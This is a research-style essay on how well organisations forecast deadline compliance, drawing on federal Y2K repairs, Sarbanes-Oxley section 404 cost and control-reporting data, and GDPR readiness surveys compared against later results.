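Some of the gain came from changes to the list of mission-critical systems. The list grew from 7,649 systems in May 1997 to 8,589 that November, then shrank to 7,336 in May 1998. Nextgov's *OMB confident most fed systems ready for 2000* (1999) put it at 6,190 a year later. Defense alone cut its list from 3,695 to 2,915 between August 1997 and early 1998, mostly by reclassifying systems as less than critical. Hamre attributed the first part of the cut to "better criteria". A member of Horn's staff called the government's reclassifications "a bit suspicious".

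In mid-1999 agencies had 410 unfinished systems, according to Computerworld's *97 critical us gov t systems y2k compliant*, which left 5,780 compliant, or 93 percent of the list. If the list had stayed at its May 1998 length, and none of the systems that dropped off it had been ready, the figure would have been 79 percent. The true gap is probably smaller, since agencies had always planned to retire about 4 percent of their systems. Redefinition also can't explain most of the progress, because the number of compliant systems doubled over that year, from 2,914. Agencies added about 240 compliant systems a month, up from about 100 a month in the previous half-year, but well short of the fourfold acceleration that Willemssen had said they needed.

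Cutting systems from the list was sensible if they didn't matter, and the Commerce sample suggests that many didn't. GAO had urged the government to set clearer priorities. But a critical system left off the list could go unrepaired without affecting the percentage, as could have happened with the census systems.

Cost forecasts were much worse than date forecasts. In May 1997, agencies expected to spend $2.8 billion. The estimate rose to $3.9 billion that November, $5.0 billion in May 1998, $6.8 billion in early 1999 and $8.38 billion by December 1999, three times the first figure. The government-wide total kept rising, the same one-sided pattern that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in public works, but individual agencies revised their estimates in both directions. In August 1997, the Department of Transportation raised its estimate from $92 million to $265 million while four others cut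 theirs by a combined $16 million, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997).

Bruce McConnell of OMB explained in late 1998 that costs were rising while the list of systems shrank because agencies needed more independent validation of their repairs. This checking made the agencies' reports more reliable but pushed costs further above the original budgets. The Defense Department's estimate rose by $591 million in that quarter. Some of the later growth came from last-minute retesting and from commercial products that manufacturers belatedly found to be faulty. Agencies may also have asked for more because Congress had just set aside emergency money, though the totals don't distinguish padding from real need. Because the deadline was fixed, errors in the original plans showed up in the budget and the list of systems.

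### What happened on 1 January 2000

The new year brought some failures, mostly minor. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes several. The Defense Department could not process data from a satellite-based intelligence system, used backup procedures and restored full service on 3 January. An airport system that warns of sudden wind changes failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. OMB had declared air traffic control ready two weeks earlier. By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their own systems. Oregon paid some benefits a day late.

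GAO concluded that the repairs had worked, and that critical services could have failed if government or business had neglected the problem. Some direct evidence supports this. Reviewers found date errors in systems that agencies thought were finished, and the Medicare claims show what happened where people had not made the repairs.

Skeptics concluded that the threat had been overstated. They could point to countries that started late or spent little and still had few serious failures. Ten of the 11 compliant systems in the Commerce sample had needed little or no repair. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had listed more than 6,000 building products by mid-1998. Only 5 percent were noncompliant, and some of those would merely print the wrong year. A Senate committee argued that late starters had gained enormously from others' experience, since companies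 and industry groups had published their solutions online.

Both readings are probably partly right. The fault was real, and repairs prevented some failures, but many unrepaired systems would have caused only a nuisance. Nobody compared repaired and unrepaired versions of the same systems on a large scale, so we don't know how many failures the repairs prevented. The quiet January is also only modest evidence that 99.9 percent of systems were compliant, because a faulty system that rarely used dates could have passed the new year unnoticed. But if agencies had badly misreported the state of systems that people used every day, such as those for benefits or air traffic, the failures would have been hard to hide.

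### Why this deadline held

Congress could not postpone the year 2000, so agencies could not ask for more time, but the date could still have arrived with their work unfinished. OMB's decision to move its target from November 1999 to March 1999 also mattered, because it left nine months to finish late systems. Under the November target, a similar delay would have run into the new year.

Those nine months were useful because OMB and the agencies used them to work on the most important services first. In March 1999 OMB named 42 high-impact programs, later 43, and made a lead agency responsible for each, including the work of its outside partners. By mid-December, agencies had tested 30 of the 43 from end to end. States ran ten of the remaining 13, and federal agencies had less control over those.

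Contingency plans reduced the damage that a wrong readiness forecast could do, though they didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Only four agencies had drafted plans by May 1998, according to Route Fifty's *GAO exec*, but by December 1999 OMB described agencies' plans as sound. When the satellite system failed, Defense already had a backup procedure.

Outside verification influenced agencies' forecasts. Defense's auditors issued more than 200 reports, and the department called auditing a major factor in its success. Publicity also helped. The Department of Energy said that Horn's report cards got senior managers' attention. GAO raised concerns about Medicare's repair program in 1997 and 1998, and managers responded by making the work their top priority. Early in 1999, reviewers still rejected Medicare's claims of progress, which left most of the year to fix the problems they had found.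 Few problems affected Medicare's operations in January 2000.

GAO drew its lessons largely from the people who had run the effort, and they were likely to credit their own actions for its success. GAO held a meeting of 22 officials and private-sector participants and collected lessons from nine agencies, but did not assess whether the agencies' lessons were valid. The contribution of each measure is also uncertain because there was no comparable group of agencies that had money and a fixed date but no auditors. The evidence for verification is stronger than for the other measures because reviewers named particular systems that agencies had wrongly counted as ready, and the agencies then fixed them.

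Companies left far less information about their readiness that can be checked against results. GAO reported that many feared being sued over statements about their products, and that legal concerns kept them from discussing their own readiness. In January 1998 the Department of Health and Human Services asked more than 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment to verify that their products would work. By May about 1,600 had replied, and many of those made no electronic equipment. In October 1998 Congress gave companies limited legal protection for disclosures about their readiness, and the Senate committee later found that nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its compliance. Customers had little way to check these self-assessments.

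## How far off were companies about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

Outsiders could check companies' statements about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act far better than their statements about the year 2000. Each year, a large public company had to report whether its financial controls worked, and its auditor had to give an opinion on the same controls as of the same day. Companies also told survey researchers how much they expected the first year of compliance to cost, and later how much it had cost.

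### What section 404 requires

Most internal controls over financial reporting are routine. For example, a company may have one person approve a payment and another record it, or compare its ledger with its bank statements every month. Section 404(a) of the act covers management's assessment of these controls, and section 404(b) covers the auditor's opinion on them.

In the first years, auditors followed a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act created to supervise them. Charles River Associates' *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005) sets out the standard's three grades of problem. A control deficiency exists when a control doesn't let staff prevent or catch errors in time. It is a significant deficiency if there is more than a remote chance that a more than trivial error will get into the accounts. It is a material weakness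 if there is more than a remote chance of a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors. Under the SEC's rule, management cannot call its controls effective if they have even one material weakness. An auditor who finds one gives an adverse opinion.

Companies have to disclose only the material weaknesses that remain at the end of the year. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, collected figures on 90 large companies from their auditors, the four biggest accounting firms. On average, these companies had fixed 271 deficiencies before their first year-end and had about 77 left, of which 74 were in the mildest grade and three were significant. The 90 companies had five material weaknesses in total. Nobody had to grade the fixed deficiencies, so some of them may have been material weaknesses earlier in the year.

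### The first-year bill

In May 2003, Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, surveyed 83 companies about section 404. They expected the work to take about 6,000 hours on average (Journal of Accountancy, 2004). In another survey in January 2004, more than 300 companies expected roughly 12,000 hours from their own staff and 3,000 from outside help, besides the auditor's work (Accounting Today). In March 2005, when most large companies had to file their first reports, 217 companies told FEI how many hours they had spent. *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive* (Schwartz, 2005) gives averages of 26,758 staff hours and 8,340 hours from consultants, vendors and auditors, for a total of about 35,000, nearly six times the 2003 forecast.

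FEI also asked about money. The averages below come from Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*.

| Average per company | Forecast, January 2004 | Forecast, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | $0.61 million | $1.28 million | $1.34 million |
| Consultants, software and other vendors | $0.73 million | $1.04 million | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's section 404 fee | $0.59 million | $0.82 million | $1.30 million |
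| Total | $1.94 million | $3.14 million | $4.36 million |

The first year of compliance cost 2.25 times the January 2004 forecast and 1.39 times the July forecast. Companies' own staff time accounted for 55 percent of the increase between January and July. After July the staff estimate rose by only 4 percent, and consultants, vendors and auditors accounted for almost all the rest of the increase. By the middle of 2004, companies knew fairly well how much work their own people would do but still didn't know what outsiders would charge.

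Companies had some excuse in January, because the auditing standard was not yet final. Financial Executives International (FEI) said at the time that companies and auditors could only estimate the effect on fees. Bill Sinnett, FEI's research manager, suspected that companies also hadn't realized how much documentation the rule required, an example of scope discovery. A shortage of specialists probably also contributed to the later jump in outside costs. Thousands of companies needed them in the same months, and FEI (2006) told the SEC that trained staff were scarce and that audit firms had raised their hourly rates significantly in 2004 and 2005. A company that budgeted at ordinary rates would have underestimated its costs even if it had counted the hours correctly.

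These ratios compare averages for different groups of companies, because the same members did not necessarily answer each survey. In *Ask FERF about ... Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 compliance costs*, Sinnett explains that this worried FEI's staff, so in March 2006 they asked companies for their 2005 costs and the percentage change since 2004. The answers implied that the first year had cost about $4.5 million, close to the $4.36 million reported in the previous year's survey.

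That supports the reported cost, but it doesn't test the forecasts. The January 2004 survey included some companies with less than $25 million in revenue, while the March 2005 respondents averaged $5 billion. If January's group had more small companies, its average forecast would look too low even with every company's forecast correct. The July comparison is probably safer, because staff costs barely changed between July and March, which would be surprising if the March companies were much larger than the July ones.

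FEI's dollar figures also depend on the assumed wage. FEI priced staff time at $50 an hour, while SEC (2009), a study by the agency's economists, used $121. At the higher rate, the first-year cost would be about $6.3 million, still 2.2 times the January forecast repriced at the same rate.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, had a larger overrun than FEI's average company. Amy Kwan, who ran its compliance program, said at a 2004 conference that she had estimated 40,000 hours of labor and that the total had grown to 130,000, or 3.25 times as many (Gibson, 2005, *Sarbanes-Oxley*). The SEC had extended Cisco's deadline to July 2005, so the final total may have been higher. Kwan also said that Cisco wanted some business benefit from the work beyond meeting the law, so part of the overrun may have been optional.

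Some companies spent much less. Allmerica Financial, an insurer, put its cost at between $500,000 and $1 million and said it had saved a couple of hundred thousand dollars by removing duplicated work. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, said it had been compliant from the start and only had to document its processes differently. Ameritrade, a stockbroker, hired no consultants because it had followed the framework behind the rules since 2001. Gibson doesn't report what these three had forecast, so we can't judge their accuracy. Their experience suggests that a company's bill depended heavily on the state of its controls beforehand, and many companies seem to have learned what that state was only by doing the work.

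### Did the savings arrive?

In March 2005, companies that had just overrun their budgets forecast that the second year would be much cheaper. About 85 percent expected their non-auditor costs to fall, by an average of 39 percent, and 68 percent expected their auditor's fee to fall, by an average of 25 percent. Those forecasts imply a fall in total cost of about 35 percent if the averages apply to all companies, or about 28 percent if the remaining companies expected no change. Total cost actually fell by 16.3 percent, to $3.8 million. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* reports that staff time fell by 11.8 percent, outside costs by 22.7 percent and the auditor's fee by 13 percent.

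The companies' experience of the first year had improved their forecasts, but they were still too optimistic. They spent between 1.2 and 1.35 times what their answers had implied.

The auditors' forecast looks much more accurate. For the Charles River Associates study, the four accounting firms predicted that their large clients' costs would fall by 46 percent, from $7.8 million to $4.2 million. Governance Focus' *Audit Law's Costs Decline, Survey Shows* (2006) reports that a year later costs had fallen by 44 percent, from $8.51 million to $4.77 million. Auditors saw many clients at once, so they may have known better which costs would not recur. But the firms commissioned both studies and supplied the first set of estimates.

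Falls of 44 percent and 16 percent in the same year are hard to reconcile. The samples differ, since the accounting firms' figures cover companies with revenue above $700 million. Both sponsors also had something to gain. The accounting firms were defending a rule that brought them fees, and FEI quoted its smaller figure in a letter asking regulators to loosen the auditing standard. Neither average came from audited accounts. The SEC's economists later checked the audit fees reported in their own survey and found them close to companies' official filings, but they could not verify the survey's other figures.

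Costs kept falling after that. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) put the average for 2007 at $1.7 million, less than the $1.94 million companies had forecast in January 2004. Staff hours had fallen to 11,100, also slightly below the original forecast. The early forecasts were therefore arguably right about the normal cost of compliance and wrong only about how soon companies would reach it.

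The early forecasts should be judged against first-year costs, because FEI had asked about the first year. A finance director who budgeted $1.9 million for 2004 would have run out of money. The requirement also became lighter in 2007, when regulators adopted a new auditing standard and gave management its own guidance, partly to cut duplicated work. In FEI's survey for that year, 68.5 percent of companies said they had identified fewer key controls. The early forecasters could not have foreseen that change, so any later fall in costs that resulted from it isn't evidence that their forecasts were accurate.

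Learning seems to explain much of the fall, though its share is hard to estimate. Companies had already used fewer hours in 2005 than in 2004, before the new standard. In the 2007 survey, companies reported 8.6 percent fewer staff hours than in the previous year, so they had needed only about 12,100 in 2006, compared with an average of 22,786 in the survey for 2005. If the two groups of companies were alike, most of the reduction came before the 2007 reforms, but FEI warned against comparing its surveys directly because respondents changed from year to year.

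The SEC's economists found that both experience and the reforms reduced costs. The average cost for companies with an auditor's opinion fell from $2.87 million before the reforms to $2.33 million after them. Companies in their second year of compliance spent significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had spent before, a difference that experience can't explain. For companies in their first year, the average decrease was not statistically significant, so setting up the process apparently remained expensive under the lighter rule.

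### The regulator's $91,000

Critics of the act often compare these costs with the SEC's estimate, made when it adopted its rule in 2003, of $91,000 a year per company. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Small Business* (Sullivan, 2007), written by the US government's chief advocate for small firms, compares that estimate with FEI averages of $3.8 million for larger companies and $935,000 for smaller ones. On those figures, the SEC's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 42.

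The comparison is unfair in several ways. The SEC said explicitly that its estimate excluded the auditor's attestation, which cost FEI's companies an average of $1.3 million in the first year. Lee explains in *About That $91,000* that the SEC calculated the number to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies estimate how many hours their forms will take. The SEC multiplied hours by wages, so the number left out software, equipment and travel. It also left out the cost of having good controls in the first place, because a 1977 law already required them. Companies that had neglected their controls for years had to catch up in 2004, and they probably included some of that expense in what they told FEI.

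The $91,000 is also an average over three years and about 13,600 companies of every size. The SEC assumed that the second and third years would each cost 75 percent less than the first, so its estimate implies about $182,000 in the first year and $45,500 in each of the next two.

The fairest test of the SEC's estimate is the spending of companies that had to produce only management's assessment. Most were small, and many were complying for the first time. The SEC's economists found that they spent an average of $336,000 in the year after the 2007 reforms, with a median of $162,000. That average is nearly twice the implied first-year figure. The gap would be wider if staff time were valued at the $200 an hour that the SEC assumed in 2003 instead of the $121 that its economists used later. The SEC had also expected small companies to spend less than the average. Its estimate was therefore too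 low even for what it covered, but probably only by a factor of two or three.

Two estimates for small companies differ by a factor of 12, and neither is very reliable. FEI's figure of $935,000 came from a survey taken before small companies had to comply, with only 36 respondents outside the group of larger companies. Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that specializes in section 404 work for small companies, later put their average first-year cost at $78,474, including $53,724 for management's assessment. It had cost data from only 29 companies, and it extrapolated the auditor's share from larger companies' fees.

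The SEC still bears some blame. Its cost-benefit analysis used the paperwork figure as the cost of implementing section 404(a) and gave no other total. Eight organizations had told the agency that its draft estimates were much too low, and Intel thought they were low by a factor of at least 100. Few offered figures of their own. The SEC raised its estimate in response, and correctly warned that large companies would pay far more than the average and that many would exceed it in the first year. The assumption of a 75 percent fall did not hold for larger companies, whose total costs fell by between 16 and 44 percent in the second year. According to Lee, the agency now separates paperwork from other compliance costs.

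### Management's findings and the auditor's

Executives had been judging their own controls for two years before auditors had to. Since August 2002, section 302 of the act has required a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports and state their conclusions about its controls. In 2003, 99 of 5,333 companies, or fewer than 2 percent, reported ineffective controls in their filings, according to figures in Compliance Week, a trade publication. The share rose to 8.4 percent in 2004 and 14.7 percent in 2005, when the first section 404 reports arrived. The increase probably came from companies starting to test their controls properly, with an auditor about to do the same, since ineffective controls are unlikely to have become nearly eight times as common in two years.

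The best direct comparison is *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses* (2009), which covers 451 larger companies whose first section 404 reports were adverse. Only 27 percent of them had used their section 302 statements earlier in the same fiscal year to warn investors about any of the problems. Some of the others could not have known, since many weaknesses come to light only when a company closes its books. *Second Year 404 Dashboard* (Cheffers and Whalen, 2007) found that more than half of the first year's adverse opinions involved material or numerous adjustments at the year-end or at the auditor's request.

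Companies were more likely to give early warning if their weaknesses were more severe or their auditors were more diligent and independent, and less likely if they were about to sell shares. This pattern fits strategic misstatement better than ignorance, although a company preparing to sell shares might also have been growing fast and known less about its own condition.

By the time a company files its annual report, management and the auditor almost always agree on whether its internal controls are effective. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) calls the differences between their conclusions negligible. This is weak evidence that management can judge its controls alone, because an executive is unlikely to report that they are effective when the auditor is about to say otherwise.

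The share of adverse opinions in the first year was higher in later counts. It was 12.75 percent in mid-May 2005, according to Compliance Week. By early October, Gaynor (2005), an SEC official, had counted 487 adverse opinions in 3,460 filings, or 14.1 percent. Cheffers and Whalen first put the full-year share at 15.9 percent, then raised it to 16.9 percent after some companies revised their reports. Troubled companies tend to file late, and the earliest figure was about a quarter below the final one.

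Even the final figure was lower than many outsiders had expected. Some experts had predicted that 20 percent of companies would fail, and others had guessed 30 to 40 percent. Martin Caine, an accountant, thought these predictions described the worst case and that auditors later found other controls that made up for the faulty ones. As with the year 2000 repairs, the most pessimistic forecasts came from people outside the organizations doing the work.

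In the second year, the adverse share fell to 10.5 percent. Among the first 3,000 or so filers of the third year, it was 5.4 percent, and Cheffers and Whalen expected late reports to raise it by no more than a couple of points. They concluded that companies' controls had improved dramatically. Companies had hired staff and repaired systems, so their controls probably did improve somewhat, but the adverse share would also have fallen if auditors and managers had become less strict or less thorough.

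### Weaknesses that neither side reported

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors that could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4 percent had reported a control weakness when they published the wrong figures. The rest, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. The share that reported their weaknesses also declined over time, which counts against the idea that adverse opinions became less common simply because controls improved.

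A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses before the correction and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted a weakness when they made the correction. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 30 percent did so in time to warn investors.

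These rates probably understate how well reporting works across all companies. A company that finds a weakness early and fixes it may never publish a wrong figure, so it won't appear in either sample. Hindsight also affects the rates, since a control that looked adequate in March can look inadequate once someone has found the error it let through. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction.

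*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that had to amend their first section 404 reports to admit material weaknesses. Both management and the outside auditors had missed these weaknesses. An auditor's opinion is better evidence than an executive's certificate, but a clean opinion doesn't prove that the controls work.

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report one if their auditor put in more effort, or if they had recently brought in new managers or a new auditor, who had less reason to protect earlier judgments.

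In the follow-up study, companies that had reported their weaknesses before a correction were about 6 percent more likely to face SEC action afterward than companies that had not, and 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class-action lawsuit. Their top managers were 15 to 26 percent more likely to lose their jobs. The researchers controlled for the size of the errors and the stock market's reaction. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it.

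## Did companies meet the GDPR deadline they expected to meet?

Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the GDPR did not require companies to publish an audited assessment of their compliance each year, so most public information about their readiness comes from surveys. Consultants, law firms and trade associations asked companies how ready they would be on 25 May 2018, and some later asked how ready companies had become.

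### Forecasts from 24 to 98 percent

Many of the organizations that ran or sponsored these surveys could sell products or services to unprepared companies. Paul Hastings' *Fortune and FTSE Companies Underestimate GDPR Compliance by May 2018* (2017) came from a law firm, while IBM's *The end of the beginning* (2018) and Capgemini's *Seizing the GDPR Advantage* (2018) came from technology companies that advise clients on data protection. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, sponsored Ponemon Institute's *The Race to GDPR* (2018). Digitalisation World (2018) reported a survey by the software company SAS, and a forum post titled *ISACA GDPR Readiness Survey* (2018) summarized one by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff. MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) covered three more surveys from a single week in April. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's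 digital industry, published *3 von 4 Unternehmen verfehlen die Frist der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018) eight days before the deadline.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Hastings | July 2017 | 100 top lawyers or security chiefs at large UK companies (FTSE 350) and 100 at large US ones (Fortune 500) | 94% (UK) and 98% (US) "on track" |
| SAS | February 2018 | 183 business people involved in preparations | 49% compliant by the deadline |
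| IBM | February to April 2018 | 1,500 executives in charge of GDPR preparations | 36% fully compliant by the deadline |
| Capgemini | March to April 2018 | 1,000 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | 51% largely or completely compliant already, 28% behind but working to be ready |
| Ponemon Institute | Published April 2018 | 1,003 staff in IT, legal, compliance and privacy, in the US and EU | 52% by the deadline, 40% after it, 8% unsure |
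| Crowd Research Partners | Published April 2018 | 531 IT, security and compliance staff | 40% fully compliant by the deadline |
| World Federation of Advertisers | Published April 2018 | 44 people from 34 companies | 95% planned to be fully compliant |
| Netsparker | Published April 2018 | More than 300 security executives | 98% (2% did not expect to be compliant) |
| ISACA | April 2018 | Business technology staff | 52% by the end of 2018, 31% did not know |
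| Bitkom | Published May 2018 | 505 German companies with at least 20 employees | 24% fully compliant by the deadline |

Much of the spread between surveys comes from how they worded their questions. A company that plans to start in the autumn can call itself "on track" ten months before a deadline, whereas IBM asked respondents whether they would be fully compliant on the day. Netsparker's 98 percent is everyone who did not expect to miss the date, so it may include people who were unsure. MarTech also gave 60 percent as the share ready in the Ponemon survey, but that figure includes the 8 percent who didn't know.

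The readiness figures in Capgemini's survey of executives depended on the question. Twelve percent said they were completely compliant, 39 percent largely compliant, and 28 percent behind but working hard to be ready, while 22 percent expected to be only partly compliant by the deadline. When Capgemini asked the same executives how much longer they needed to be completely ready, only 15 percent said less than three months. Its press release, *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018), used that stricter answer. A year later, Capgemini reported that 78 percent had expected to be compliant in time, which appears to be everyone except the 22 percent who had expected to be only partly compliant.

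The "on track" answers fit badly with what the same companies had done. In the Paul Hastings survey, 94 percent of UK companies said they were on track, but only 39 percent had set up a GDPR task force and 10 percent had set aside a budget. So at least 55 of the 100 UK companies said they were on track without a task force, and at least 84 without a budget. In the US, where 47 percent had a task force, at least 51 of the 100 said they were on track without one. A company with a strong privacy team might not need a task force, and some companies may not have settled their 2018 budgets by July 2017, but that could explain only some of the 84, and hardly most of them.

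Senior people may also know less about the state of the work. Only 37 percent of the Ponemon respondents agreed that their senior leaders and board were fully aware of their organization's state of compliance, and the two surveys limited to top lawyers and security executives produced the highest figures. But IBM's respondents, who were executives running GDPR preparations, gave one of the lowest figures, so being close to the work may matter more than rank. None of these surveys compared executives' answers with those of the staff doing the work at the same company.

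The share of organizations that expected to be ready also depended on which ones were surveyed. In the SAS survey, it was 53 percent in the EU and 30 percent in the US. In the Ponemon survey, it ranged from 44 percent of companies with fewer than 500 employees to 60 percent of those with 5,001 to 25,000, and from 43 percent in retail to 63 percent in financial services.

German companies became more optimistic about meeting the deadline as it approached, according to Bitkom's surveys in 2017 and 2018, although the table might suggest the opposite. In September 2017, 19 percent of the companies already working on the GDPR expected to finish by the deadline, or roughly 12 percent of all companies if none of the others did (Bitkom, 2017). By May 2018 the share was 24 percent, but only 7 percent had already finished (Berg, 2018, *EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*). Most of those who expected to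 be done in time therefore still had work to do, with days or at most a few weeks left.

Sponsors that sell help with the GDPR benefit when companies feel unprepared. IBM's report opens with an advertisement for its security services, and McDermott Will & Emery (2018) ended its announcement by directing readers to its own model policies. This motive should lower the published readiness figures, yet Paul Hastings published two of the highest. Those figures still served its interests because it presented companies' confidence as the problem. Sponsors probably influenced the headlines more than the survey answers, as Capgemini's switch from 15 to 78 percent suggests. Bitkom, by contrast, wanted the rules relaxed, and evidence that companies were struggling helped its case.

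### What companies reported afterwards

The most comparable forecast and later result come from Germany. Bitkom's *Kaum Fortschritt bei der Umsetzung der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018) reports a second survey, taken four months after the deadline with much the same answer options. Both surveys were representative of German companies with at least 20 employees.

| State of implementation | Expected for 25 May 2018 | Reported in September 2018 |
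|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24% | 24% |
| Mostly complete | 32% | 40% |
| Partly complete | 33% | 30% |
| Only just begun | 4% | 5% |

Bitkom's figures show that the companies, as a group, predicted their position well but reached it up to four months later than expected. Bitkom judged them more harshly, calling the result sobering and saying that many companies had clearly misjudged the work. The companies were worse at predicting the continuing burden. In May, 58 percent expected the GDPR to mean more work permanently, but by September 78 percent said it did.

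*Championing Data Protection and Privacy* (Capgemini, 2019) reports that 78 percent of companies had expected to be compliant by the deadline, but 28 percent said they were compliant in June 2019, more than a year after it. Another 30 percent said they were close to compliant. This well-known 50-point gap overstates the shortfall, because the 78 percent included companies that were only "largely" compliant and companies that only hoped to catch up. Adding the "close to compliant" group in 2019 gives 58 percent, which is higher than the 51 percent who had called themselves largely or completely compliant in 2018.

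Companies did worse on Capgemini's other question, which allows a stricter test. In spring 2018, 92 percent of executives expected to be completely ready within a year, and the median forecast was between six and nine months. Fourteen months later, only 28 percent said they fully met the requirements. If the companies surveyed each time were alike, the median company was still not finished and had a slip ratio of at least 1.5.

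Forecasts made just after the deadline were no better. In June 2018, TrustArc, which sells privacy management, surveyed 600 privacy staff at companies with at least 500 employees. Silicon Republic's *Only 20pc of organisations are confident they are GDPR-compliant* (2018) reported that 20 percent said their companies were fully compliant and 74 percent expected them to be by the end of the year. No later survey found a rate near 74 percent. Capgemini's 28 percent came six months after the end of 2018, and *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), found that 9 percent of 370 respondents in the US and EU reported full compliance.

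Surveys that included companies close to compliance produced far higher figures. Cisco (2019) reported that 59 percent of organizations met "all or most" of the requirements. *Bericht zur DIHK-Evaluierung der DSGVO* (Karstedt-Meierrieks, 2019) reported that 74 percent of more than 4,500 German companies surveyed by the chambers of commerce had largely or fully finished the work. The figures from the association of privacy professionals (IAPP) differ from year to year for the same reason. Its 2018 survey with the accounting firm EY asked respondents to rate their compliance from 0 to 10, and IAPP (2018) counted the 44 percent who chose 8 or more as compliant. The drop to 9 percent a year later therefore doesn't mean that a third of companies fell out of compliance.

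*Keeping Pace in the GDPR Race* (Ponemon, 2019) reported that most organizations had missed the deadline. A year earlier, 52 percent of respondents in the US and Europe had expected to be compliant by then. The 2019 survey added China, where 29 percent said they were fully compliant, and Japan, where 32 percent did. The US and European shares were more than ten points above China's. The survey also asked respondents how their experience compared with their expectations, and 54 percent said compliance had taken longer than they anticipated. This is the closest any of these surveys came to checking a company's forecast against its own result, though memories of past expectations are unreliable.

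None of the survey organizations reported going back to the same companies. Capgemini wrote that only 28 percent "of them" made the same claim a year later, but its second survey covered ten countries instead of eight and a different set of industries. IAPP (2018) weighted its anonymous replies to match the previous year's mix of company sizes, which makes the two years more comparable but doesn't link each company's answers. The share of companies that met the deadline, among those that expected to, is therefore unknown. Treating Capgemini's two groups as one population would put it between 8 and 36 percent. For Bitkom's companies, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 100 percent, because the 24 percent that had finished in September could be exactly the companies that had expected to, or entirely different ones.

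### Can a company ever finish?

Many privacy specialists object that these surveys measure whether companies have finished complying, which they consider impossible. Michaela Angonius, who headed regulation and privacy at the telecoms company Telia, told Capgemini that "the GDPR is not something you will ever be done with". In the 2018 IAPP survey, 19 percent of respondents not yet fully compliant never expected to be. The view has become more common, or at least companies now express it more readily. Bitkom (2026) reported that 86 percent of German companies consider data protection work never fully complete.

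On this view, a "yes" in a survey measures confidence. Capgemini's footnote defines compliance as the company's own interpretation of fully meeting the requirements, so two companies in the same condition could answer differently. McKinsey's *GDPR compliance since May 2018* described many businesses relying on manual processes and temporary controls. One company might call that compliant, while another might wait for its new software before claiming compliance. The 9 percent among privacy professionals also fits, since the people who know the law best may be the least willing to claim they meet all of it.

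The objection explains the low figures for full compliance in 2019, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Executives who said in 2018 that they would be completely ready within nine months were using the same vague standard and expected to meet it. If full compliance has no end, they misjudged the kind of task it was. Part of the error probably arose because companies didn't know how much work they had to do, since Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom observed that many noticed how far behind they were only while reviewing their processes.

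The objection is also weaker against answers such as "mostly complete", which don't require perfection. The share of German companies that were mostly or fully done was 64 percent in September 2018. *Datenschutz als Daueraufgabe für die Wirtschaft* (Dehmel, 2021) put it at 57 percent in 2020 and 65 percent in 2021, and Bitkom (2026) put it at 71 percent in 2024, the highest yet. Some of the variation may come from the questions, since by 2020 "fully" also required a process for reviewing the measures. Even so, the share rose only seven points in six years, although most companies had planned to finish in 2018.

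Bitkom's *10 Jahre DS-GVO* (2026) makes progress look much faster by comparing the 71 percent with 7 percent in early 2018, which it describes as the share of companies that had fully or mostly implemented the rules. In Bitkom's May 2018 survey, however, 7 percent was the share that had finished completely, and the question had no option for "mostly". If the 7 percent comes from that survey, only the 71 percent includes companies that had mostly implemented the rules.

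### Tests that did not rely on companies' word

Some GDPR duties are specific enough for an outsider to test. A website that relies on consent to track visitors must get it through a clear action by each visitor, and a company must normally answer a person's request for a copy of their data within a month.

Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent pop-ups made with the five most popular consent tools on 680 of the most visited websites in the UK. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met three minimum conditions: visitors had to give consent explicitly, rejecting all tracking had to be as easy as accepting it, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. These conditions are the researchers' reading of the law, and site owners might dispute the one about rejecting tracking. All the sites had installed a consent tool, so their owners had not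 simply ignored the GDPR.

In three rounds between 2015 and 2019, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020, *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*) posed as ordinary users and asked the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany for their personal data. Vendors properly fulfilled at most 53 percent of the requests in any round, and around a fifth to a quarter of vendors could not be reached or never replied. The share of fulfilled requests fell between the GDPR's start and the last round, which suggests that some companies made an effort for the deadline and then let it lapse.

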